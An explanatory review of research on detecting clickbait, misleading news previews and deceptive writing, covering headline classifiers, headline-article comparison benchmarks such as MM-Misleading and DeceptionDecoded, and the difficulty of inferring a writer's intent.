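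Prompted GPT-4o scored higher than BERT on all three collections, so small trained models don't always beat large prompted ones. BERT had at most 2,400 training headlines, which may have been too few. Scores varied more with the collection than with the method. The new method scored highest on all three collections, but its score was 20 points lower on the third than on the first.

Accuracy on the first collection fell from 94.5 to 91.4 percent when the team replaced the two opposing arguments with a single argument for the correct label. The method depends on GPT-4o being able to argue persuasively for a wrong verdict, so a persuasive explanation from such a model is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

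### Naming the tactic

A bare label doesn't tell readers what to watch out for. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* therefore adds a second classifier, which names the tactics in a headline. There are ten of them:

- curiosity gap
- exaggeration and hyperbole
- emotional triggers
- sensationalism
- lists and superlatives
- ambiguous references
- direct appeals to the reader
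- unfinished narratives
- unexpected associations
- provocative questions

To get labelled examples, the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite real news headlines using particular tactics. They labelled each rewrite with the tactic they had requested, so annotators didn't have to identify it and possibly disagree. This assumes that GPT-4o used the requested tactic and no others.

A clickbait headline can fit more than one category. In one published example, GPT-4o turned "Meta AI spending plans cause share price slump" into "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" The label is "curiosity gap", but the new headline is also a question, and "huge" and "tumbling overnight" make the event more dramatic. A classifier that answered "provocative question" would lose credit even though that answer is sensible. Several categories also overlap by definition. For example, an ambiguous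 reference is one way to open a curiosity gap.

GPT-4o wrote every clickbait headline in the collection, while people wrote the others. BERT may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as clickbait, in which case its detection score of 0.91 would not carry over to clickbait by human writers.

A tactic label also doesn't show whether the headline misleads. The Meta rewrite adds "overnight", which isn't in the original, so it may mislead if the shares fell over several days. The label would be "curiosity gap" either way.

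### Learning to recognise the outlet

*ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different detector from the browser extension of the same name, reports 96.9 percent accuracy on a collection of 32,000 headlines. This is the highest accuracy among the detectors here that read only headlines. Chakraborty and colleagues created the collection for *Stop Clickbait* (2016), and Scott used it to count "this" and "these". Its labels largely depend on which outlet published the headline.

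Mordecki and colleagues explain that this makes the task too easy. A classifier can score well without distinguishing teasing headlines from plain ones in the same outlet, because it can learn the outlets' usual subjects instead. For example, it can associate quizzes and celebrities with one label and elections with the other.

Chawla and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. They trained one version only on counts of word types, punctuation marks, words and characters. It had no information about what any headline meant but reached 88 percent accuracy.

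The same problem may affect the detector that scored 0.909. One of its three sources appears to be the same collection, with 32,000 headlines from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and similar sites. Michaluk and colleagues list its collection method as undocumented. They also split their headlines at random, so the same outlets can appear in both the training and test sets.

Labelling whole outlets produces wrong labels too. Annotators individually judged the 8,313 articles in *RoCliCo*, a Romanian collection from six news sites, and the share of clickbait ranged from 17 to 71 percent per site. Labelling everything on the worst site as clickbait would therefore be wrong for 29 percent of its articles. In *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo*, Broscoțeanu and Ionescu (2023) trained their models on three of the sites and tested them on the other three, so recognising an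 outlet could not help. Two classifiers that used only headline features scored 0.72 and 0.77 for clickbait. Their best model, which compared the headline with the article, scored 0.89.

*Baitradar* (2025), which detects clickbait YouTube videos with about 98 percent accuracy, was trained on labels given to whole channels, so it could have learned to recognise channels instead of clickbait. To check this, its developers tested it on 20 non-clickbait videos from PewDiePie, whose channel was labelled as clickbait in their data, and it classified more than 90 percent of them correctly. This suggests it wasn't just recognising PewDiePie's channel, but 20 videos from one channel are little evidence about the others.

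### Cues that change direction

A detector can also fail on new headlines because the cues vary. Chawla and colleagues found that clickbait in the 32,000-headline collection was longer than other headlines, typically about 8 words, but Kuntur and colleagues describe clickbait as typically shorter. Numbers are just as unreliable. They raise the baitness score because lists are common in English clickbait, but in the Croatian collection they were 1.3 times as frequent in ordinary headlines. Kuntur and colleagues count numbers towards both baitness and informativeness, which is reasonable because a number can state a fact, as in "23%", or introduce a list meant to attract clicks, as in "23 reasons".

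Pronouns seem to be a more consistent sign of clickbait across languages. They were 1.9 times as frequent in Croatian clickbait as in other Croatian headlines, and Chawla and colleagues also found more of them in English clickbait.

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply on a new collection of headlines. The model behind *Deep Breath* (2023), a small browser-extension project, had about 85 percent accuracy in training and about 45 percent on a separate set of headlines. Its developers blamed faulty labels in the second set, and they may be right. The two sets were also labelled in different ways, so the result mixes a failure to generalise with a change in the task.

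### Sober headlines and playful ones

Anđelić and colleagues looked at the Croatian headlines that prompted models got wrong under several prompts. The ordinary headlines that the models wrongly flagged as clickbait mostly had dramatic wording, quotation marks, exclamation marks or numbers. Two of them hid nothing from the reader. One reported that five American soldiers had been killed in Iraq within 24 hours, and the other, which had two exclamation marks, invited readers to enter a competition for the best business idea.

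The clickbait the models missed was neutral and serious in tone but left out something important. One headline translates as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing". It has no exclamation mark or superlative, and it doesn't identify the man. Another reports that a son is on a political party's list of candidates while his father is on the electoral commission, without naming either man. To notice the omission, a model has to work out what a reader would still want to know, which it can't do by counting the words in the headline.

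Word order seems to have surprisingly little effect on at least one detector. When Chawla and colleagues shuffled the words of headlines, their model's prediction changed by only 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. They present this as a strength, and it is useful against typing errors and attempts to fool the system. But shuffling can destroy a sentence's meaning, so a detector that gives nearly the same answer afterwards must rely heavily on which words appear and much less on their combined meaning.

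Better training won't fully solve the problem, because some of the necessary information is outside the headline. Mordecki and colleagues labelled the golfer's positive coronavirus test and the Real Madrid player's differently because of when the news appeared, but they gave their classifiers no dates. Whether a headline misleads also depends on the article. If researchers found that tea itself caused cancer at any temperature, "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer" would be a fair summary, but a detector that reads only headlines would give it the same score either way.

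## Checking the headline against the article

A checker that reads the article as well as the headline can find out that the danger in hot tea is the heat. It then has to decide whether the nine-word headline matches the whole article, which depends on what counts as a match.

### Incongruent headlines

A headline is incongruent if it doesn't accurately represent its article. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer", from the website of the British newspaper the *Express*. The article quotes an expert who called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". The headline leaves out "a" and "environmental", so many readers will think air pollution is *the* leading cause. The article also quotes someone who says smoking has a much bigger effect.

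In 2017 Volvo announced that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor, though many would also have a petrol or diesel engine. Reuters wrote that Volvo would "go all electric", and the title of Volvo's own press release used the same phrase. Nothing in that phrase would alert a clickbait detector, and even an outlet with a good reputation can publish misleading wording.

*BaitWatcher* (2020) shows a cruder mismatch, in which a headline promises the benefits of yoga but the article mainly advertises a new yoga programme. Counting shared words wouldn't reveal this, because both texts are about yoga. *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text* (2018) instead trained neural networks that build a representation of the article, from words up to paragraphs, and relate it to the headline.

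Chesney and colleagues also considered using data from the Fake News Challenge, a competition with about 50,000 pairs of headlines and articles. Its labels recorded whether the article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a position, or was unrelated. The researchers decided that "disagrees" was too strong a test, because a headline can exaggerate an article without contradicting it. Many of the pairs also matched a headline with an article it wasn't written for, so those pairs couldn't show how an editor had represented the story.

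### When the article supports the headline

Chesney and colleagues suggested textual entailment as one method. A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text would normally conclude that the statement is true. The air pollution headline fails this test because a leading environmental cause isn't necessarily the leading cause.

The hot-tea headline passes, because its article does report a link between hot tea and cancer. The false belief comes from the reader's next step:

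- The article entails the headline.
- The reader infers from the headline that tea itself is the danger.
- The article doesn't entail that tea itself is the danger.

An entailment test applied to the headline checks only the first line. This may partly explain why entailment scores matched human labels so loosely in the video study by Sung and colleagues.

Another real headline about tea is harder to classify. Technology Networks' *Drinking Hot Tea Associated With 5-Fold Increased Risk for Esophageal Cancer* begins by limiting the finding to people who also drink alcohol and smoke. The study followed more than 450,000 people in China. It found no link between daily tea and this cancer in people who neither smoked nor drank to excess, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *hot tea consumption associated with increased esophageal cancer risk*. The article entails the headline if the headline means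 that the association exists in some group, but not if it means that tea drinkers in general have five times the risk. Most readers will choose the general meaning because the headline doesn't limit the claim to any group.

### Two impressions of one story

Li and colleagues built their MM-Misleading benchmark to compare the article with what a reader would conclude from the preview. It contains 6,000 news previews, each with a picture, a headline and a full article. A model that can process both images and text judges each preview in three steps:

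1. It sees only the picture and headline. Playing an average news reader, it describes what they show and what event they imply. This is the preview impression, U_p.
2. It reads the article and does the same again. This is the informed understanding, U_c.
3. It gets the preview, the article and both descriptions, decides whether the preview is misleading, and explains why in at least 100 words.

If h stands for the model, y for its verdict and r for its reason, the procedure is:

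U_p = h(preview)

U_c = h(article)

(y, r) = h(preview, article, U_p, U_c)

The instructions for the last step are to compare the nature and status of the event, its causes and effects, who is responsible, and how severe it is. A preview is misleading if the article significantly corrects, restricts or overturns the reader's impression of any of these, but not if it only adds detail.

Here is how the hot-tea headline might go through the steps:

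| Step | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| U_p | A study has found that hot tea raises the risk of cancer. Tea drinkers may want to switch to something else. |
| U_c | People who drank a lot of very hot tea had a higher risk, and any drink above 65 °C may cause cancer. People should let their drinks cool. |
| Verdict | Misleading, because the cause changes from tea to heat. |

The verdict depends heavily on U_p. A language model's training data probably includes text about hot drinks and cancer, so the model may write that "very hot drinks can damage the throat", which an average reader wouldn't get from the headline. U_p would then match U_c, and the headline would pass because of the model's background knowledge. The last step is also open to dispute, since a lenient judge could say that the article only adds how hot the tea was and how much people drank, and count that as detail.

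### How the models did

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available models on 1,000 previews, half of them misleading. The table shows five of the eight, plus two versions of a model the team trained for the task. The counts are calculated from the published recall figures. "8B" means a model has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and "Thinking" marks models that reason at length before they answer.

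| Model | Accuracy | Misleading previews caught (of 500) | Honest previews wrongly flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 210 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 70% | 355 | 160 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 70% | 395 | 200 |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 72% | 290 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 380 | 20 |
| OMGuard, trained on verdicts only | 84% | 375 | 35 |
| OMGuard, full version | 86% | 440 | 80 |

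The ordinary Qwen models rarely flagged honest previews as misleading, but they missed many misleading ones. The 8B model detected 42 percent of the misleading previews, and the 235B model, almost thirty times as large, detected 76 percent. An older model, LLaVA-7B, labeled every preview honest and so scored exactly 50 percent.

With reasoning, the 8B model caught 145 more misleading previews but wrongly flagged 135 more honest ones, so its accuracy hardly improved. Li and colleagues call this overthinking, meaning that the model treats small, harmless differences between a preview and its article as signs of deception.

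These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Teaching a small model to compare

OMGuard is Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training on 5,000 labelled previews. Each training example included the picture, the headline, the article, and the U_p and U_c that GPT-4.1 had written. The model learned to produce the reason and then the verdict, by minimising:

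loss = −log P(r, y | picture, headline, article, U_p, U_c)

When OMGuard judges a new preview, it first writes its own U_p and U_c. Li and colleagues didn't train it to reproduce a given U_p and U_c, because two readers can describe the same preview differently and both be right.

The training raised accuracy from 68 to 86 percent, the same as the 235B model, but OMGuard catches more misleading previews and raises more false alarms. On a feed where one preview in ten is misleading, its error rates would produce 88 correct warnings and 144 false alarms per 1,000 previews, compared with 76 and 36 for the 235B model. An editor checking a few headlines before publication might prefer OMGuard, while a platform that puts public warnings on posts would probably want the larger model.

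Li and colleagues also trained a version on the verdicts alone, without the reasons. It caught fewer misleading previews, and they suggest it relied on superficial patterns. But it raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the full version, so it may simply have been more cautious about calling previews misleading. The two versions differed in accuracy by about 20 previews in 1,000, which could be due to chance.

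When Li and colleagues replaced the untrained 8B model's impressions with those of GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose by 13 points. The same replacement raised OMGuard's accuracy by only 4 points and the largest models' by almost nothing. The untrained 8B model apparently had more trouble working out what the preview and the article conveyed than comparing the two. However, GPT-4.1 also helped to make the labels, so its impressions probably lead other models towards its own verdicts.

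### Who decided which previews mislead

GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the previews independently and agreed on just over 84 percent. Li and colleagues discarded the rest, so the benchmark's scores measure agreement with both models on the easier cases. On the full collection, with GPT-4.1's labels as the answer key, Gemini would have scored only about 84 percent.

This also affects the comparison between OMGuard and the 235B model. OMGuard was trained on 5,000 verdicts from the same two judges, while the larger model had to infer the judges' criteria without that training.

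Li and colleagues answer that they cared more about reliable labels than about covering borderline cases, which is a reasonable choice for a first benchmark. They also had three people check a random sample of 200 verdicts. The checkers agreed with 94 percent of the verdicts, and their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81. For the impressions and the corrected headlines, kappa was between 0.82 and 0.86. These values are much higher than in the studies where people labelled headlines from scratch.

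Part of the difference must come from removing unclear cases. The procedure probably contributed too, because the annotators saw the model's impressions, verdict and reason before they said whether they agreed. A fluent explanation can persuade people of a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. Asking the annotators to judge each preview before seeing the model's answer would have been a stronger check.

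Some published examples suggest the labels are too broad. One preview has the headline "Democratic presidential candidate Bernie Sanders campaigns in Columbia SC on Monday", but the article is about anger at Wall Street among both Democrats and Republicans. The benchmark counts the preview as misleading because readers would expect a story about a routine campaign stop. But Sanders did campaign there, so readers would be wrong only about what the article covers.

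In the headline of another example, Lila Tretikov acknowledges concerns about machines taking over human tasks. The article is about her appointment to run Wikipedia, the controversy over it, and her plans, which include more automation. Both ordinary Qwen models labeled the preview honest because the article only added to it. Li and colleagues count this as an error, but under their own instructions a preview is fine if the article merely supplements it, so there is a good case for the Qwen models' label. Some of the low recall in the table may come from a different idea of "misleading" rather than a failure to notice omissions.

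The source of the headlines may explain these examples. Li and colleagues took their material from *Visual News* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection compiled to train models to write captions for news photographs. It pairs over a million pictures from *The Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post* with their captions and articles, and keeps the articles' titles only as additional data. The headlines that Li and colleagues print read like those captions, and when they have the model correct a headline, they tell it to return a "Rewritten_Caption".

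Even if the benchmark consists largely of captions, it remains a useful test because the models still have to compare a short text with a long one. But a caption is meant to describe a photograph, not summarise the article, so it naturally leaves out background. A model judge attributed 323 of the 500 misleading test previews, about 65 percent, to missing background or conditions. That share may be different for headlines that editors wrote to represent a story.

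### Rewriting the headline

A model that can explain what is wrong with a headline can also try to fix it. Li and colleagues allowed at most three extra words. That was the only limit in the "free-form" setting, while the "minimal-edit" setting also required the model to keep the headline's style and structure. The corrected Sanders headline replaced "on Monday" with "amid bipartisan anti-Wall Street sentiment". One annotator thought it was still misleading because readers would expect a story about Sanders.

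GPT-5 wrote the reference corrections, fixing 78 percent of the 500 misleading test previews in the free-form setting and 54 percent with minimal edits. The team tested the other models only on the 265 previews that GPT-5 had fixed both ways, so the free-form success rates below apply to headlines already known to be fixable.

| Model | Given the reference explanation | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
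| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 56% |
| OMGuard | 95% | 75% |

A model working alone first has to notice that the preview is misleading, and most failures occur at this step. It also has to understand why the preview is misleading. When the models received only the verdict "misleading", with no explanation, their success rate dropped to 17 percent.

OMGuard does just as well with minimal edits, at 94 percent with the reference explanation and 75 percent without it. But its edits seem to depart largely from the original style, which it was instructed to keep. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, its minimal edits scored only 29 for similarity to the original headlines, against 62 for GPT-5's and 52 for the 235B model's. Li and colleagues note that some models succeeded by breaking this rule, and the criticism applies to OMGuard too.

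A correction counted as successful if the labelling procedure no longer found the preview misleading. Rony asked readers factual questions about his corrected headlines, which is a better test of whether a correction works. Li and colleagues had people check 100 corrections, and the checkers agreed that 95 percent were no longer misleading. But the checkers had seen the article and the explanation of the original fault, unlike someone scrolling through a feed.

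### When the picture misleads

A picture can create a false impression that no headline will remove. Li and colleagues give the example of David Kato, a Ugandan gay rights activist. The headline said he was murdered after winning an injunction to stop a newspaper called *Rolling Stone* from publishing the names of gay people. The picture showed the newspaper's sensational coverage. Like the vaccine headline about the doctor, the Kato headline gives the order of events and leaves readers to infer the cause. According to the article, police had arrested a suspect and blamed a personal dispute, though activists doubted their account.

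The rewritten headline mentioned the arrest, the dispute and the activists' doubts, and said there was no confirmed link to the injunction. The model judge still called the preview misleading because the picture pointed to the newspaper. This verdict is debatable, since the article leaves the motive open and a reader who suspects a connection may be right. The headline also said that no connection had been confirmed.

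Another model judge sorted the misleading previews by whether the headline or the picture was mainly to blame. Free-form rewriting fixed 88 percent of the headline cases and 46 percent of the picture cases. It fixed 78 percent overall, which implies that the picture was mainly to blame in about a quarter of the previews.

For 20 previews that rewriting had failed to fix, the team generated new pictures to suit the articles, and the success rate rose to 90 percent. The team suggests that software could help editors choose a more representative photograph from the archive, but doesn't recommend putting generated pictures in the news.

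Pictures also help models detect misleading previews. Without pictures, average accuracy fell by 13 points, so a checker that compares only the headline with the article will miss some of these previews.

### When the article has the same gap

MM-Misleading treats the article as the full story. Suppose the article about military ballots in the trash had, like its headline, left out that there were only nine. U_p and U_c would agree, and the headline would pass. A checker can find this kind of omission only by consulting other sources.

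OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares a news item with other coverage of the same events. It collects reports from the preceding days (three, for example), picks those closest in meaning to the item, and splits everything into sentences. A language model then compares the item's sentences with those from the other reports, and writes down whether the item omits something and the motive for omitting it, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A neural network combines the sentences and motives, and passes the result to an ordinary misinformation detector.

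This improved every detector the team tried. With BERT, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake items rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on English posts and from 0.79 to 0.84 on Chinese ones. A prompted language model gained the most, rising from 0.56 to 0.73 in English.

However, these tests label items as "real" or "fake", so the gains show that missing context helps to predict falsehood, which is different from finding true items that mislead. In the main example, a post claims that Chicago officials have an official policy of protecting "criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph detected that the post left out the city's dispute with the Trump administration over funding and policing. That context matters, but what the post asserts is also objectionable.

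The other coverage may not be essential either. When Wang and colleagues had a language model guess what an item left out, without any other reports, BERT still kept more than half of its gain. The language model may have drawn on information about the events in its training data. Its guesses may also have reflected its judgment that the item was dubious, which would help the detector even if nothing was missing.

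Honest reporting leaves things out too. In a sample of 500 items in each language, real news was more likely to simplify complex issues, while misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people affected. A language model did the sorting, so these are rough patterns. They still suggest that an omission alone doesn't show that an item is deceptive.

The motives OmiGraph infers are also guesses. The detector did worse without them, but a false guess can still help predict a label, and the team didn't compare the motives with what any writer had intended. MM-Misleading avoids this problem because U_p and U_c depend only on the preview and the article, so the hot-tea headline gets the same verdict whatever its editor intended. An editor can use such a check on a colleague's headline without accusing anyone. But detecting deception requires evidence about the writer's aim, which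 *Seeing Through Deception* supplies by fixing the aim before generating each example.

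## Judging whether the writer meant to mislead

A headline and its article can show that readers will form a false belief, but they seldom show whether the writer wanted that. *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of how models that process text and images detect fake news, therefore treats intent as a hidden probability, separate from whether the content is authentic and whether its parts agree. A simple rule determines how far a text should change that probability.

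### How much a text can reveal

The rule uses odds. A probability of 20 percent means one chance for and four against, so the odds are 1/4, or 0.25. Someone who already knows that a headline misleads can update the odds that the writer meant it to:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a deceiver is to write this text than an honest writer who has made an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of misleading health headlines are deliberate, and that a deceiver is 1.5 times as likely as a mistaken editor to leave out "very" before "hot tea". The odds of deceit rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27 percent, so error is still more likely. The four imagined histories of this headline all ended in the same nine words, so a judge who sees only those words has little evidence of the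 writer's intent.

A pattern across headlines can be much stronger evidence of intent than a single headline. Suppose one writer has produced eight headlines that each distort a study, and all eight exaggerate the danger. Honest errors might exaggerate it half the time and play it down the other half. If a deceiver always exaggerates, each headline has a likelihood ratio of 2, and eight independent ones have a combined ratio of 2⁸ = 256. The odds that the writer meant to mislead rise from 0.25 to 64, which is a probability of about 98 percent.

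That figure assumes that the errors are independent and that honest errors understate as often as they exaggerate. But a writer who thinks "linked to" means "causes" may repeat the mistake eight times. The eight headlines then count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the probability of deceit is only 33 percent. Honest errors will also lean toward exaggeration if writers rely on press releases that already exaggerate. If 70 percent of honest errors exaggerate, the ratio for eight headlines drops from 256 to about 17, and the probability of deceit drops to 81 percent.

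A third explanation, besides deceit and error, is click selection, in which software keeps the most clicked version of each headline. If exaggeration attracts clicks, all eight headlines will be exaggerated even if nobody intended it. Suppose that before reading them, we gave deceit and click selection a probability of 20 percent each and honest error 60 percent. The eight headlines almost rule out honest error, but they leave the other two at about 50 percent each. Eight more exaggerated headlines wouldn't help distinguish them, because both explanations predict exaggeration. That would take other evidence, such as a message in which an editor admits to knowing what readers will think.

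### Where intent labels come from

To score a model's judgments of intent, researchers need texts whose intent they know. The easiest way to get labels is to ask readers what they think the writer was trying to do. In *Exploring news intent and its application*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew on research about intentional action to build NINT, a framework that divides intent into components. The labels in their collection, NewsINT, record "perceived news intent", meaning intent as readers see it.

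Reader-perceived intent is worth measuring for some purposes, such as studying trust, because people who think an outlet is manipulating them may stop trusting it whether or not they are right. But it is a poor ground truth for deception because readers don't notice the most skilful deceivers. Readers can also suspect the wrong party, like those who blame The Verge for a headline that Google rewrote.

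Researchers can avoid this problem by asking writers what they believe, or by giving them an aim before they write. The label is then based on the writer's stated belief or assigned aim instead of a reader's guess. Both methods make the writing somewhat artificial, because someone who misleads on request may not write like someone who does it for money or votes.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

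Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked writers what they believed. They count an argument as deceptive if it contradicts its writer's reported belief, whether or not it is correct. By this definition, someone who thinks camels store water in their humps but argues that they store fat is being deceptive, even though the claim is true, while someone who argues that they store water and believes it is honest but mistaken.

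The DEFABEL collection contains 2,803 short arguments in three sets, two German and one English. For the first German set, participants argued for an assigned statement and then said whether they believed it. Asking afterwards is a weakness, because arguing for a statement can change whether people believe it.

For the other two sets, the team therefore recorded beliefs first. Each participant read five pairs of opposing statements, on subjects such as gluten-free bread and phone charging, and picked the statement they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. Then they wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The team promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants the texts would appear in a public forum.

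Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying. Lying takes effort, so liars should write shorter, simpler texts, and avoid "I" to distance themselves from what they say. The team measured more than 50 such features. None correlated with deception to a statistically significant degree in any of the three sets, and no correlation was larger than 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

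Some of the cues were weakly and inconsistently linked to deception in four older English collections. In a collection of opinions on controversial issues, people used "I" more when they were sincere, with a correlation of 0.30. They mentioned people by name more often when lying in that collection, but participants in another, who described their plans for the coming week, did so more often when telling the truth.

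Detectors did no better than the individual cues. The team trained several classifiers on the features and a BERT-type model on the texts, and prompted four general language models. On 150 English arguments, half of them deceptive, accuracy ranged from 47 to 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The BERT-type model reached 78 percent on the collection of opinions, so the method could learn a pattern where there was one. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that such patterns come from how researchers collected the texts.

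### From trust to suspicion

The prompted models started with a strong truth bias, meaning they called most texts honest regardless of the evidence. People have the same bias, which is one reason researchers don't rely on them to label deception. The bias is sensible where nearly everyone is honest, but half of these arguments were dishonest. The table shows how the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, changed with the prompt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

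| Prompt | Deceptive arguments flagged (of 75) | Honest arguments flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 12 |
| Detailed advice on signs of deception | 17 | 22 |
| Detailed advice, reasoning step by step | 31 | 32 |
| Detailed advice and four examples, reasoning step by step | 38 | 33 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the model more likely to label both honest and deceptive arguments as deceptive. In the first German set, it also made the model worse at telling them apart. With four similar arguments in the prompt as examples, reasoning raised the share of deceptive arguments it flagged from 56 to 66 percent, and the share of honest ones from 52 to 77 percent. One step-by-step prompt produced a seemingly good F1 of 0.73 for deception, largely because it led a model to call everything deceptive. This shift occurred mainly in smaller models. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama kept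 their truth bias under every prompt, and they were not much more accurate.

Some results were better than chance. On the larger part of the first German set, GPT-4o-mini flagged 27 percent of the deceptive arguments and 11 percent of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If a reader already saw a 20 percent chance that an argument was deceptive, a flag would raise it to about 38 percent. This is probably because people disbelieve false statements more often than true ones, so a model that only flags false claims will still catch some people who didn't believe what they wrote. On the corresponding English arguments the rates were 12 and 13 percent, so a flag was no evidence of deception.

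The models' explanations also suggest that they were checking facts, although the prompt told them that intention mattered more than accuracy. The team grouped the reasons that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave for its wrong answers. It often labelled deceptive authors honest because their claims were accurate, their tone was sincere or they expressed a personal belief. When it labelled honest authors deceptive, its most common reason was that they had misrepresented facts or science.

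Mistral's fact-checking was also unreliable. The published examples include four arguments about whether camels store fat or water, two for each answer, with one sincere author on each side. Mistral called all four truthful, and its explanations described both fat and water as correct. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but these explanations contain no usable evidence about what any author believed.

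Velutharambath and colleagues blame the task more than the models. They suggest that a liar trying to persuade people uses the same techniques as a sincere debater, so their texts may not differ. They therefore doubt that text alone can reveal deception when little is at stake, and they advise against using text-based deception detectors for important decisions.

This is convincing for the kind of text they collected. However, their participants were following instructions and had little to lose, so they were more like debaters arguing an assigned side than people trying to swindle someone. Thomas Carson doesn't think hardened negotiators lie when they bluff each other, and he might not count what these participants did as lying either. People with more at stake may reveal their deception, and features that nobody measured may turn out to matter.

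Headline writers have a lot in common with the debaters. They write in a practised style, can revise, and have about nine words in which they might give themselves away, compared with the 90 or so that the English participants used. But a headline comes with an article, which shows what its writer could have known.

### Distorting the news to order

*Seeing Through Deception* tests what models can do with that extra evidence. Wu and colleagues took 2,000 news photographs, with their captions and articles, from Visual News, a collection that Li and colleagues also used for MM-Misleading. They had GPT-4o play a news creator. To mislead readers, it chose up to three areas of society to influence, such as public health or political polarisation, and wrote a plan for doing so. It then rewrote the caption to suit the plan, or described a changed picture for an image generator to make.

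Each original was turned into six new versions, three with a new caption and three with a new picture. In each set of three, one version distorted the story subtly, one distorted it badly, and one stayed faithful to the article. The resulting benchmark, DeceptionDecoded, has 12,000 items, each with an intent assigned by its creator.

In one original caption, local people place flowers at the edge of the site where flight MH17 crashed in Ukraine. In the faithful version, residents lay flowers at the perimeter. In the subtle distortion, they gather near the wreckage, "seemingly indifferent", and in the significant distortion, they celebrate.

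Three graduate students compared 240 of the new versions with the originals and judged whether each could mislead an average reader. Their majority verdict matched the label for 99 percent of the captions and 89 percent of the pictures. Nearly all their disagreements were about subtle distortions. For example, one original caption described a wolf pack in Yellowstone National Park, and the new one warned of a "dangerous wolf pack" near popular hiking trails. One view was that nothing in the original placed the wolves near trails or visitors, while the other was that the warning was reasonable because Yellowstone is full of hiking trails.

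Wu and colleagues asked 14 models whether the creator had intentionally distorted each item. The table shows seven of the models' results on captions when they had access to the article and were prompted to look for inconsistencies.

| Model | Subtle distortions caught | Significant distortions caught | Faithful captions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 93% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 72% | 94% | 11% |
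| GPT-4o | 70% | 93% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 90% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50% | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 46% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 16% | under 1% |

The larger models did well on captions, so Wu and colleagues' claim that they struggle seems harsh. Changed pictures were harder. GPT-4o caught 52 percent of the subtle changes and 69 percent of the significant ones, and it wrongly flagged 22 percent of the faithful pictures. The smallest models hardly flagged anything, and two of them called every item honest.

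GPT-4o's success depended mostly on the article. With only the picture and caption, it caught 22 percent of the subtle distortions and 52 percent of the significant ones. With the caption and article but no picture, it caught 63 and 88 percent. This makes sense because mourners and indifferent bystanders can look alike in a photograph.

GPT-4o-mini caught 37 percent of the subtle distortions when given the caption and article, but only 19 percent when also given the picture. A picture that fit the false caption apparently made the caption more credible to the model. The published figures for these tests don't include false alarms, so the model may also have become less suspicious of honest items.

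### Polished lies and lurid ones

The misleading captions in DeceptionDecoded have a sober, professional tone. When Wu and colleagues rewrote some of them to sound sensational, models caught more of them. For example, they changed "Terrorist attack causes massive fire on M6" to "Catastrophic terrorist attack ignites inferno on M6". The central claim is equally false in both versions. Polished wording seems to have made the deception harder for models to detect, much as sober wording did for clickbait in the Croatian study.

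The test has two weaknesses. Some rewrites changed the tone but also added claims, such as the "terrified residents" in the M6 caption, which gave the models more to object to. The comparison also covers only misleading captions, so it doesn't show whether lurid wording helped the models tell true from false or just made them flag more captions. *From What Is Said to Why It Is Framed*, by Kong, Luo and colleagues, reports a related problem with short news videos, where models struggle to separate style from factual evidence.

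Wu and colleagues also had models name the areas of society that the creator wanted to influence. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.57 for subtle caption distortions and 0.76 for significant ones. However, 87 percent of the subtle captions had "psychological and emotional manipulation" among their aims. If F1 pools all the answers, someone who always named that aim and public health would score about 0.60 on the subtle captions and 0.61 on the significant ones. That person would already know that every item was misleading, whereas GPT-4o had to notice this first. Still, only the result for significant distortions is good evidence that GPT-4o could identify an aim.

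### What a hint changes

Wu and colleagues then added a hint to the prompt. In the trusting version, they told the model that the item came from reputable outlets and was unlikely to contain intentional distortions. In the sceptical version, they told it that such distortions were likely. For captions and pictures combined, GPT-4o detected 71 percent of misleading items without a hint and only 29 percent with the trusting hint.

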